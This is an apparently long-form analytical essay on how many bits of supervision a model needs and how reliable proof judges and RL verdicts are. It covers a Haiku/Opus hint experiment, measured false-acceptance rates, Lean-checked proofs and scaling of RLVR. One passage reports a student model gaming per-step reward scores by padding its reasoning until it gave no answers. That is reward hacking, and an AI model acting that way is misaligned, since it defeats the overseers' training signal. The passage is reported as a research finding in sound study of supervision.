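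OpenAI has used almost the same quantity to forecast its models' abilities. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average of −log(pass rate) on problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, falls approximately as a power of training compute. OpenAI fitted the curve to smaller models, trained with up to 1,000 times less compute, and it correctly predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of the problems. Suppose that ten times the compute halves the average. A problem that follows the average and takes 10 selection bits would then take 5 with ten times the compute and 2.5 with a hundred times, so its pass rate would rise from about one in 1,000 to one in 32 and then to about one in 6. Individual problems don't always follow the average, and performance on some can get worse with scale.

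*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a similar curve with an added constant for the part that more compute doesn't remove. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) extends the analysis to several attempts per problem. On HumanEval, the negative log of the probability that at least one attempt succeeds falls as a power of the number of attempts, and it falls faster for models trained with more compute.

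These studies average in different ways, which can change the result considerably. If one problem has a pass rate of one in two and another has a pass rate of one in a billion, averaging their selection bits gives about 15 bits, while averaging their pass rates gives 25%, which corresponds to only 2 bits. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* averages the logarithms of the pass rates, whereas *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* takes the logarithm of the pass rate for the whole benchmark.

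Adding up selection bits across tasks can also exaggerate how much help a student needs. Suppose a student has a pass rate of one in 1,000 on each of 100 theorems because it rarely thinks of using induction. Selecting a correct proof takes about 10 bits per theorem, or about 1,000 bits in total. A hint to use induction may take only a few bits, and it could raise all 100 pass rates. Yudkowsky makes a related point about the chess computer Deep Blue, which had to search for good moves in every game even though its programmers wrote the program only once.

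### Ten answers from a stronger model

The study that measured compression also tested how much a few bits can improve a model's answer. Its protocol, based on the game Twenty Questions, used two Anthropic models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.5. Haiku first solves a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises the solution. Opus sends at most 10 bits. In principle, Haiku doesn't need to send the questions, because Opus's side can reproduce them by running its own copy of Haiku.

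The test covered eight benchmarks: school word problems (GSM8K), three subjects from the MATH competition problems, graduate science questions (GPQA), simple Python tasks (MBPP), the AIME mathematics competition and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It focused on problems that Haiku had got wrong and a larger Claude model had got right. With ten answers from Opus, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of these problems on GSM8K, MATH and GPQA, and 7% to 38% on MBPP, AIME and HLE.

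The researchers also ran two variants for comparison. In one, Haiku answered its own questions, so it received no outside information. In the other, Opus wrote the questions as well as the answers.

| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
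| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| GPQA | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| MBPP | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| HLE | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

Pooled over all 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 19% by questioning itself and 21% with Opus's answers, so most of the recovery didn't depend on Opus. When Opus also wrote the questions, Haiku recovered 25%, with the clearest gains on MBPP and HLE. But a question such as "Did you allow for negative numbers?" gives Haiku a hint about where the mistake might be, so in that case Haiku received more information than the ten bits in the answers.

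Some of the recovered problems probably needed only a second attempt. The researchers had classified each problem from a single run, and when Haiku retried 39 AIME problems it had previously solved, it failed on 59%. A problem with a 40% pass rate takes only 1.3 selection bits, and a model that fails on it once may well succeed the next time.

The transcripts also suggest that Haiku often gained little from the answers themselves. In 31% of the recoveries, Opus answered "yes" to every question. In another 37%, most answers were "yes" and one or two corrected a misconception. In one example, a shopping problem with $5 of food and $11 of other goods after tax, Haiku asked whether the total was $16 and Opus answered "no". The researchers credit this answer with exposing an arithmetic error, but $16 is correct, and Haiku gave it in the revised solution. In an AIME example, Opus wrongly rejected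 two correct statements about how to count the solutions, and Haiku still reached the right number.

Haiku's questions used the available bits inefficiently. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so Haiku could identify it with ten questions about its binary digits, without any mathematical reasoning. With Opus answering, Haiku recovered only 7% of the AIME problems. It tended to check its solution step by step, and if the initial approach was wrong, the questions could miss the mistake. On the Python tasks, it asked about type hints and error handling when the bug was elsewhere. Going from 10 questions to 100 gave small and inconsistent gains. Recovery rose from 23% to 28% on GSM8K but stayed at about 8% on HLE.

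The researchers describe the protocol as compression, in which ten bits replace a full response from Opus. They report that the ten bits are between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of that response. The lower figure corresponds to a response of about 1,000 tokens at 16.6 bits each. At 3 bits per token, the ten bits would be about 0.3% of the same response. Haiku writes its own solution and often still gets it wrong, so the ratio doesn't compare two ways of sending the same text.

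A scheme closer to selection bits would have Haiku write N solutions and Opus pick the best, which takes log₂ N bits. Ten bits would be enough to choose among 1,024 solutions. The researchers explored this idea, but it made the responses so much longer that the gain in compression disappeared.

In all of these tests, the stronger model provided the answers and the weaker model used them. Under weak supervision, Opus would instead write the solution and Haiku would have to answer questions about it, including on problems that Haiku can't solve. If Haiku's answers were right 75% of the time, with random errors, ten of them would carry at most 1.9 bits about the truth. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a weak supervisor could supply the bits that Opus did. The researchers warn that a model's answers can mislead when the model doesn't know the solution.

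### When the student never succeeds

If the pass rate p is zero, −log₂ p has no finite value and the number of selection bits is undefined, because no message can pick out a correct proof from a list that doesn't contain one.

In practice, it's difficult to tell a zero pass rate from a very low one. A language model usually gives every possible text some probability, although sampling methods that exclude improbable tokens can reduce some of these probabilities to zero. If 1,000 attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the pass rate is below about 0.3%, which means the task takes at least 8.4 selection bits, but it could take 12 or 12,000.

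*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a formal version of this limit for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward function picks the best. The theorem compares the model with a reference that performs well on the task. Suppose only 5% of the reference's answers are more than 1,000 times as probable under the reference as under the model. With about 9,200 samples, the expected reward is at most 0.06 below the reference's, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the ratio is larger than 1,000, the number of samples required grows in proportion, so it doubles with each additional bit.

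The theorem assumes that the reward function scores answers correctly. Counting the bits needed to select a correct output also doesn't establish whether a supervisor can recognise one. Ten bits are enough to identify a correct proof among a thousand attempts, but a supervisor who can't follow the proofs doesn't know which ten bits to send.

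## What a judge must know to give a correct verdict on a long output

In 2015 the mathematician László Babai announced a fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. A serious error in it went unnoticed for 14 months, until Harald Helfgott found it, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Experts needed that long to reach the verdict "wrong", which takes only one bit to send.

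The longer an output is, the more a judge may need to know to give a correct one-bit verdict on it. Two results from theoretical computer science show when a judge does not need this extra knowledge.

### Comparing an output with a correct copy

The simplest judging task is to check whether an output is identical to a correct one. Suppose the student holds a string of n bits, the judge holds another, and they want to know whether the strings are equal. Communication complexity, a field Andrew Yao founded in 1979, studies how many bits the student and judge must exchange to find out, ignoring how much computing each does.

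If the student and the judge use no randomness and allow no errors, they must exchange at least n bits in the worst case, so they can do little better than sending a whole string. There are 2^n cases in which both hold the same string. With fewer than n bits there are fewer than 2^n possible conversations, so two of these cases, with strings x and y, must lead to the same conversation. If the student then holds x and the judge holds y, each receives exactly the messages it would receive if the other held the same string, so they wrongly conclude that the strings are equal.

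With randomness and a small chance of error, a constant multiple of log n bits is enough. The student treats the bits of its string as the coefficients of a polynomial. It picks a random number r, evaluates the polynomial at r modulo a prime, and sends r and the result. The judge does the same calculation at r with its own string and compares the results. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than n points, so an accidental match is improbable if the prime is much larger than n. With a prime just below 2^25, a 50-bit message is enough to compare two 2,000-token proofs of 33,200 bits each, with a chance of missing a difference below 0.1%. A second random number reduces this chance to less than one in a million.

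This saves communication, but the judge still needs all n bits of a correct output to compare with. It also works only if every correct output is identical to that reference. A judge who compared each attempted proof of a theorem with a single reference proof would reject almost all correct proofs.

### Reading only a few letters of a proof

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, from the early 1990s, removes the need for a correct copy. Anyone who has a formal proof can rewrite it so that a verifier can check it with 99% accuracy by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen letters, however long the proof is. The rewritten proof is longer than the original, but only by a polynomial factor.

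Such sampling would fail on an ordinary proof. If one token in 2,000 is wrong, a reader who samples 20 tokens has a 1% chance of seeing it. The rewriting uses error-correcting codes, which spread the content of every step across the whole text. Any text offered as proof of a false statement must then fail a fixed share of the verifier's small consistency checks. If that share were 10%, for example, 44 random checks would miss the problem less than 1% of the time, however long the proof was.

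The theorem assumes that the statement is formal and that fixed rules determine what counts as a proof. The student must rewrite its proof and commit to the text before it knows which letters the verifier will read. The verifier still reads the whole statement, and its computing time grows with the statement's length. Passing the test shows that a correct proof exists, but not necessarily that the student's original argument was sound.

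An informal plan doesn't meet these assumptions. Suppose a plan for testing a drug relies on a blood test that doesn't track the disease. The text can still be consistent, so no rewriting can spread the mistake to places where a random check would find it. A judge who doesn't know how the blood test relates to the disease could compare every line with every other line and still miss the mistake.

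### How far to trust an acceptance

Judges of informal work make mistakes in both directions. Let t be the rate at which a judge accepts correct outputs and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the student's pass rate is p, a share pt of all outputs is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. Bayes' rule gives

probability that an accepted output is correct = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f).

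The same rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that the output is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after acceptance = p ÷ (1 − p) × t ÷ f

If a student has a pass rate of 1%, 100 of its 10,000 outputs are correct. A judge that accepts 95% of correct outputs (t = 95%) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 5%) will accept 95 of those 100, along with 495 of the 9,900 wrong outputs. Only 95 of the 590 accepted outputs, or 16%, are correct. Rejections are far more reliable, since 9,405 of the 9,410 rejected outputs are wrong.

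Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of bits. Before the verdict, the odds against a correct output are 99 to 1, so reaching even odds takes log₂ 99, or 6.6, bits of evidence. An acceptance supplies log₂ (95 ÷ 5), or 4.2, bits. That is 2.4 bits short, so the odds are still about 5 to 1 against a correct output.

Averaged over acceptances and rejections, this judge's verdict carries about 0.04 bits of information about whether the output is correct, well below the one-bit limit.

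When the pass rate is low, the bits of evidence a judge needs to reach even odds almost exactly equal the number of selection bits, so a task with 10 selection bits needs a judge with t/f of about 1,000. The table shows the share of accepted outputs that are correct when t is 95%.

| Student's pass rate | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
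| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

A judge can be good enough for one student but nearly useless for a weaker one, or for the same student on harder problems. Harder problems often lower the pass rate and raise f.

### How often people and models accept flawed proofs

The values in the example are close to what researchers have measured for people. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. They had the official solutions where available, could decline to grade a proof, and for most of the project also had an AI-written summary of possible flaws in the proof. They judged 43% of the proofs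 correct.

Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − e)² + e², which gives e = 5%. If e is the same for correct and wrong proofs, t is 95% and f is 5%.

The real value of f is probably higher, because Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose when a judge overlooked an error. If all of them arose this way, the judges would accept every correct proof and about 8% of the wrong ones. Errors that both judges miss produce no disagreement, so even 8% may be too low. The models' solutions gave little help in finding errors, since only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect ones contained a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

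The researchers also tested models as judges on 292 proofs, 36% of which were correct. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 89.3%. Accuracy counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together, and a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. If GPT-5's error rate was the same for correct and wrong proofs, it accepted 10.7% of the wrong ones (f). If all its errors were wrong acceptances, f was about 17%.

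Giving the models a correct solution made little difference. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.0%, and the other models' changes ranged from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 4.7. The judge has to find an error in an argument that may take a different approach from the correct solution, whereas a correct copy would be enough if the task were to compare strings.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a small test that measured f directly on harder problems. GPT-5 judged 48 attempts at two problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven of them, so f was 14.6%. With so few proofs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 27%. Every acceptance was a mistake, even though GPT-5 judged about 85% of the proofs correctly.

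More recent models still accept some incorrect proofs, even under a stricter rule. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three cheap models a correct proof and a grading guide for each of 1,000 attempts. When all three had to accept an attempt, 85.5% of the accepted attempts were correct by the human grades. On a sample of 200 attempts, the three models' combined verdicts agreed with the human grades about as well as the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much more expensive.

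The next table puts these measurements into the formula. Because the studies don't all report both t and f, most rows need an assumption.

| Judge | Assumption | t/f | Evidence from an acceptance | Accepted outputs correct, pass rate 50% | Accepted outputs correct, pass rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad judges | Equal error rates of 5% | 19 | 4.2 bits | 95% | 16% |
| Olympiad judges | They only overlook errors | 12 | 3.6 bits | 92% | 11% |
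| GPT-5, 292 proofs | Equal error rates of 10.7% | 8.3 | 3.1 bits | 89% | 8% |
| GPT-5, 48 wrong proofs | It accepts every correct proof | 6.9 | 2.8 bits | 87% | 6% |
| Three cheap models, unanimous | Half of the 1,000 proofs were correct | 5.9 | 2.6 bits | 86% | 6% |

The judges look similar and fairly reliable when half of the outputs are correct, but when only 1% are correct, all of them accept far more wrong outputs than correct ones.

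### Why asking again adds little

If a judge's errors were independent, judging each output more than once would quickly solve the problem. Each acceptance would multiply the odds that the output is correct by t/f, so two acceptances from the judge with t = 95% and f = 5% would multiply them by 361. At a pass rate of 1%, the share of accepted outputs that are correct would rise from 16% after one acceptance to 78% after two.

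Majority voting helps actual judges much less than it would if their errors were independent. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each proof five times and took the majority verdict. Accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.8%; with independent errors, it would have risen to about 99%. On the 48 flawed olympiad proofs, taking the majority of five GPT-5 verdicts didn't help.

Suppose that 4% of wrong outputs contain a kind of error that the judge never notices, and that on each check it accepts the other 96% at random about 1% of the time. Then f is 5%, as before. If the judge checks every output twice and requires two acceptances, f falls only to 4.01%, and the judge also rejects more correct outputs. At a pass rate of 1%, the share of accepted outputs that are correct rises from 16% to 18.5%. However often the judge repeats the check, f can't fall below 4%, and that share can't exceed about 20%.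 Similarly, collecting more labels from the same supervisor doesn't remove its systematic errors.

Each repetition of the polynomial test for equal strings uses a new random number, and for any two different strings, at most a small share of the possible numbers make the test wrongly report that they are equal. Asking a language model again changes the random choices in how it writes its answer, but not its knowledge.

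One such blind spot is the assumption that the statement to be proved is true. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes an abstract algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement. Model judges rewarded the attempted proofs, but human graders gave them zero, and one noted a failure to recognise that the statement was false. In another problem, about minimum spanning trees (the cheapest way to connect all points of a network), one direction of an "if and only if" statement was false. Some of the stronger models found a counterexample, and model judges took marks off for it.

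Judges may also miss the same errors as the student. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 77% of its own proofs, compared with 85% to 88% of proofs by three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also worse at judging their own proofs, though Qwen3 wasn't.

Asking a judge a different question can be more useful than repeating the same one. When o4-mini wrote eight proofs per problem and chose one by judging each separately, the share of correct proofs rose from 26% to 36%. When it compared the proofs in pairs and ranked them, the share rose to 47%. A judge can compare two proofs without deciding whether either is correct, but comparisons alone can't show that all eight are wrong.

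### When software can check the proof

Formal proofs allow a much lower f. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that software can check. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how little such a checker needs to know. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time, for some constant c above zero. On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a faster algorithm that an AI model had found, with a Lean proof.

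Novaknown reports that Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens, with no human input, to find its algorithm. Lean's kernel can check the finished proof without any of those tokens, and its verdict would be the same if someone had typed the proof by chance. *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) explains that a formal system separates the validity of a proof from anyone's understanding of it.

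People must still confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that no machine checks this, and it kept the file containing the statement short so that a reader could check it, which is much less work than following the whole proof. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements by hand, but he didn't compare them with the papers.

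The Lean proofs differed from the papers. OpenAI's paper gives a running time of 2^O(n log log n / √log n). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean proof has a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. Both bounds eventually fall below 2^(cn) for every positive c, so either one refutes the hypothesis. Both companies' Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers used a model of an ordinary computer. In November an independent researcher, Carlos Toledo, published checks connecting the two, though some of the connecting steps remained in prose. People can also read shorter, simpler proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

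Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object more broadly to this kind of checking. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written proof. They also prove that faithfully translating mathematics into formal language is, in a precise sense, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their objection matters most to a reader who wants to know whether the written argument is sound. If the formal statement has the intended meaning and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem holds even if the written argument has a gap.

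Translation errors can therefore set a lower limit on f. Suppose Lean accepts only one in a million invalid proofs, but 2% of wrong claims come with a formal statement that means something else and has a valid proof. The judge's overall f is then about 2%, and running Lean again doesn't change it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers that October, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and nobody had yet systematically tested the code in many of these.

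Errors in the software are easier to reduce. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends running a proof through several separately written checkers, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Five verdicts from one model lack this independence. After AI models helped people find a series of bugs in checkers in 2026, Breitner built a checker that has a formal proof of correctness. Mathematicians used it that November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

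Formal checking also requires someone to write out steps that mathematicians normally skip. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short formula built from a test that a computer can run quickly. Experts find it obvious that a computer can also evaluate the whole formula quickly, but proving this in Lean is very complicated. OpenAI has since published a Lean proof of a result in the same area, so a capable model can do this work.

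### Judging a program or a research plan

Programs fall between formal proofs and informal plans. A judge can run a program without understanding it, but the tests cover only some inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has an 82% chance of passing 20 random tests and a 5% chance of passing 300. More tests help as long as they are drawn from the inputs that matter. If the program fails only on a type of input that the tester never thought of, more tests of the usual types won't reveal the failure.

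A research plan has no equivalent of the Lean kernel, which rejects a proof if a necessary step is missing. Suppose a model proposes a trial to find out whether a drug slows a disease. The judge can recalculate the required number of patients, but to decide whether the trial will answer the question, the judge must also know how the disease progresses, what else the patients are likely to be taking and why earlier trials failed. The plan doesn't have to include any of this. A plan without a necessary control group can look complete to a judge who doesn't know that it needs one.

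The judge could instead wait for the results of the trial, but that may take years, and the results are still an imperfect measure of the plan's quality. A sound trial of a useful drug can miss the effect by chance, and a badly designed one can appear to succeed.

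## Training on pass-or-fail verdicts

Even a perfect judge can only reward outputs the student has already written. Training on verdicts therefore means searching for outputs that pass, then adjusting the student's probabilities so that it succeeds more often. When a program judges the outputs, by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

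Most of this training uses a policy gradient, where "policy" is the field's word for the student's probabilities over outputs. One round has four steps:

1. The student writes several outputs, often 8 or 16, for one problem.
2. The judge marks each output 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and usually divides by the standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
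4. The program adjusts the student's parameters. Every token of an output with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token of an output with a negative advantage becomes less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose two of eight proofs pass. The average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct proof has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a correct proof gets the same advantage, including those in a wrong turn that the student later corrected, because the verdict applies to the whole proof.

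If all eight proofs fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the verdicts then contribute nothing to the update. They also contribute nothing when all eight pass. At a pass rate of 50%, 99% of groups contain both passes and fails. At a pass rate of 1%, only 8% do, and at one in a million, about one group in 125,000 does.

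### What one verdict is worth

The alternative to a verdict is to show the student the answer. If the student gives the answer probability p, seeing it provides −log₂ p bits, while a verdict on the student's own attempt provides at most H(p) bits on average.

| Pass rate p | Bits from being shown the answer | Average bits per verdict | Average attempts until one passes | Bits in all those verdicts |
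|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 1,000 | 11.4 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 0.000021 | 1 million | 21.4 |

The weaker the student, the more information it gets from seeing the answer and the less it gets from a verdict. At a pass rate of one in a million, the answer carries about 930,000 times as many bits as a verdict. When a long output has many correct versions, −log₂ p, where p is the pass rate, counts only the bits needed to narrow the possible outputs to the correct ones. A demonstration also carries information about wording.

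Above a pass rate of 50%, a verdict carries more information than the answer. At 90%, the answer provides 0.15 bits and a verdict 0.47, because a failure would be surprising. But a verdict carries half a bit or more only when the pass rate is between 11% and 89%. A student that starts with a pass rate of one in a million must increase it 100,000-fold to reach 10%, and each verdict carries less than half a bit throughout that climb.

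Trainers therefore try to choose problems that the student solves about half the time. Self-play in games such as Go produces this success rate automatically, since a player wins about half its games against a copy of itself.

### Why the attempts cost more than the bits

At a pass rate of one in 1,000, the student needs 1,000 attempts on average to find a correct proof. The 999 failures carry 0.0014 bits each, or 1.4 bits in total, and the pass carries 10 bits. Together they carry 11.4 bits, only slightly more than the 10 bits from seeing the answer, so verdicts waste few bits.

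Most of the work is in producing and checking the attempts. If a mathematician needs ten minutes to check each proof, 1,000 proofs take 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. The student also has a 5% chance of needing more than 3,000 attempts. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs, it will accept about ten before the student writes a correct one.

After one success, the student still has to become more likely to repeat it. Standard policy-gradient training maximizes the average pass rate, so raising a problem's pass rate from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 50.1%. But measured in selection bits, the first increase is 1 bit and the second is 0.003 bits.

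Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose maximizing the average logarithm of the pass rate instead, which is the same as minimizing the average number of selection bits. Since the slope of log p is 1/p times the slope of p, a problem with a pass rate of one in 1,000 gets 1,000 times as much weight as under the standard objective. They relate the two objectives through the series

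ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

where (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Standard training keeps only the first term. If the student writes N outputs per problem, the new method optimizes the first N terms. The change to the program is small: it divides by the number of outputs that passed instead of the number written.

The researchers tested this on ImageNet, whose labels carry about 10 bits each. They hid the labels and gave the classifier only verdicts on its guesses. An untrained classifier guesses correctly about once in 1,000 times. With 1,024 guesses per image, the standard method still made no meaningful progress, while the new one came close to ordinary training on labels. About a thousand verdicts could therefore replace one label, but only with an objective that gave enough weight to rare successes.

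### Twenty steps and a single verdict

In the earlier example of a 20-step proof, the student gets each step right half the time, so it passes about one attempt in a million. If the judge gives only a final verdict, the student needs about a million attempts, or about 21 million steps, to get one pass.

If the judge instead checks each step as soon as the student writes it, and the student tries again after a mistake, each step takes two attempts on average. The student then completes the solution after writing only about 40 steps and receiving a verdict on each. These verdicts carry about 40 bits in total, compared with about 21 bits for the million final verdicts.

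The saving depends on the judge being able to tell whether a step is right before seeing where it leads. In a proof, a step can follow correctly from earlier ones and still be useless. A judge who approves such steps will lead the student to a dead end, and the student then has to go back much further than one step. Theorems on learning from step-level and final verdicts state more exactly when the extra verdicts help.

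### How many bits a training run receives

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates the information in a whole training run by counting about one bit for the verdict on each attempt. The company trained a model on about 10,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, with 32 attempts at each, so the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on verdicts without demonstrations, using 10,400 rounds of 32 questions with 16 attempts at each question. Those 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

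Both figures are based on a student pass rate of 50%. At a constant 10%, the MATH run would have supplied at most about 150,000 bits.

Thinking Machines argued that so little information should fit into a small number of parameters. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, makes it possible to test this. It leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains an add-on for each weight matrix. Each add-on is the product of two thin matrices, and the rank sets how thin they are. At rank 1, the smallest possible, the add-ons for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have about 3 million parameters in total, almost ten for every bit in the MATH run. Rank-1 training performed as well as training the whole model on two sets of mathematics problems. Other researchers have since obtained large gains by training only 13 parameters.

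The match is weaker evidence for the bit count than it appears. If the number of bits determined how many parameters are needed, a richer signal should need a higher rank. Gernitis tested this on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student report. He compared a single verdict on the final answer with a score for every reasoning step and with a larger model's score for every token. He trained with each signal at five ranks from 1 to 256, and also trained the whole model.

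Rank-1 training was about as accurate as full training with both kinds of signal. With final verdicts, it reached 55.0% accuracy and full training reached 55.3%. With a score for every token, rank-1 training reached 42.7% and full training 42.0%. Gernitis concludes that the amount of information in the signal doesn't determine the rank needed. His runs were short, however, with 1,600 outputs of at most 1,536 tokens each, so even the rank-1 add-on may have had enough capacity for everything the student learned from the per-token scores.

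The per-step scores caused a separate problem. They came from a model that didn't see the correct answer, and the student could collect more reward by writing more steps. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to between 46% and 51%, then fell to zero as the student filled its token limit with reasoning and stopped giving answers. The way the program added up the scores contributed to this collapse by making the updates too large. But the result also shows that more frequent feedback can be worse than one reliable verdict at the end.

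### Bits per token

Toby Ord, writing for Oxford Martin AIGI, estimates how much information a verdict provides per token the student must write to get it. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens for each problem from the AIME mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. Each attempt yields at most one bit, so the rate is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person more than an hour, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens, which lowers the rate to less than one bit per million tokens. The rate late in pre-training is about 3 bits per token.

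Ord cautions that his figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. A judge could also award partial credit, and a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. He adds that some bits are more useful than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether the student solved the task, but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hastily written comment on a discussion board.

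The main objection to these comparisons rests on that last caveat. Pre-training rewards the model for predicting every token, and most tokens have little to do with solving a particular kind of problem. The few bits that matter for the task may get lost among the others. A verdict carries at most one bit, but that bit is about whether the model succeeded at the task. On this view, verdict training can produce strong gains within ten rounds because all of its updates push towards the same goal.

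In Gernitis's runs with final verdicts, for example, the student's accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 52% after 1,600 verdicts, which contain at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. Before training, the student already solved 53.5% of a larger set of problems at least once in four attempts, so it probably needed to learn little more than which of its usual approaches to prefer.

Some of the bits may be about how to present an answer rather than how to do the mathematics. The program that checks an answer often looks for it in a box at the end, so a correct solution with the answer in the wrong place fails. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accepted a correct answer in any box, the untrained model's scores rose on every benchmark. They interpret part of the early gain from training on verdicts as better presentation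 of answers.

The objection also implies that if verdicts work because a few well-aimed bits are enough, they can only work when the student needs a small change. They couldn't teach a model language from scratch. Pre-training on 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each supplies up to 30 trillion bits, more than five million times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero received from its verdicts. Developers often add a "mid-training" stage on texts that resemble the target task, so the student succeeds often enough for verdicts to be informative.

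Ord's explanation for the success of verdict training is similar. He thinks such training can take a model very far in a narrow area, but that the low information rate will limit how broadly the gains spread. His example is DeepMind's game-playing systems, which became far better than people at individual Atari games, although training on one game usually made another harder to learn.

### Success within k attempts

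If the student needs only a small change, it may already have the ability, and training may only make it more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with pass rate p, the expected value is

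pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that takes 8 selection bits has a pass rate of one in 256, so 256 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Pass@256 is therefore roughly the share of problems that take 8 selection bits or fewer.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on pass-or-fail verdicts, using mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the share solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for a base model with 32 billion parameters than for its trained version. In another run, accuracy on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, fell.

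Both can happen at once. Suppose a student has pass rates of 30% on one problem and 2% on another, and training changes these to 90% and 0.1%. The average pass rate rises from 16% to 45%. But the student's chance of solving the harder problem within 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%. The average number of selection bits rises from 3.7 to 5.1, despite the higher average pass rate.

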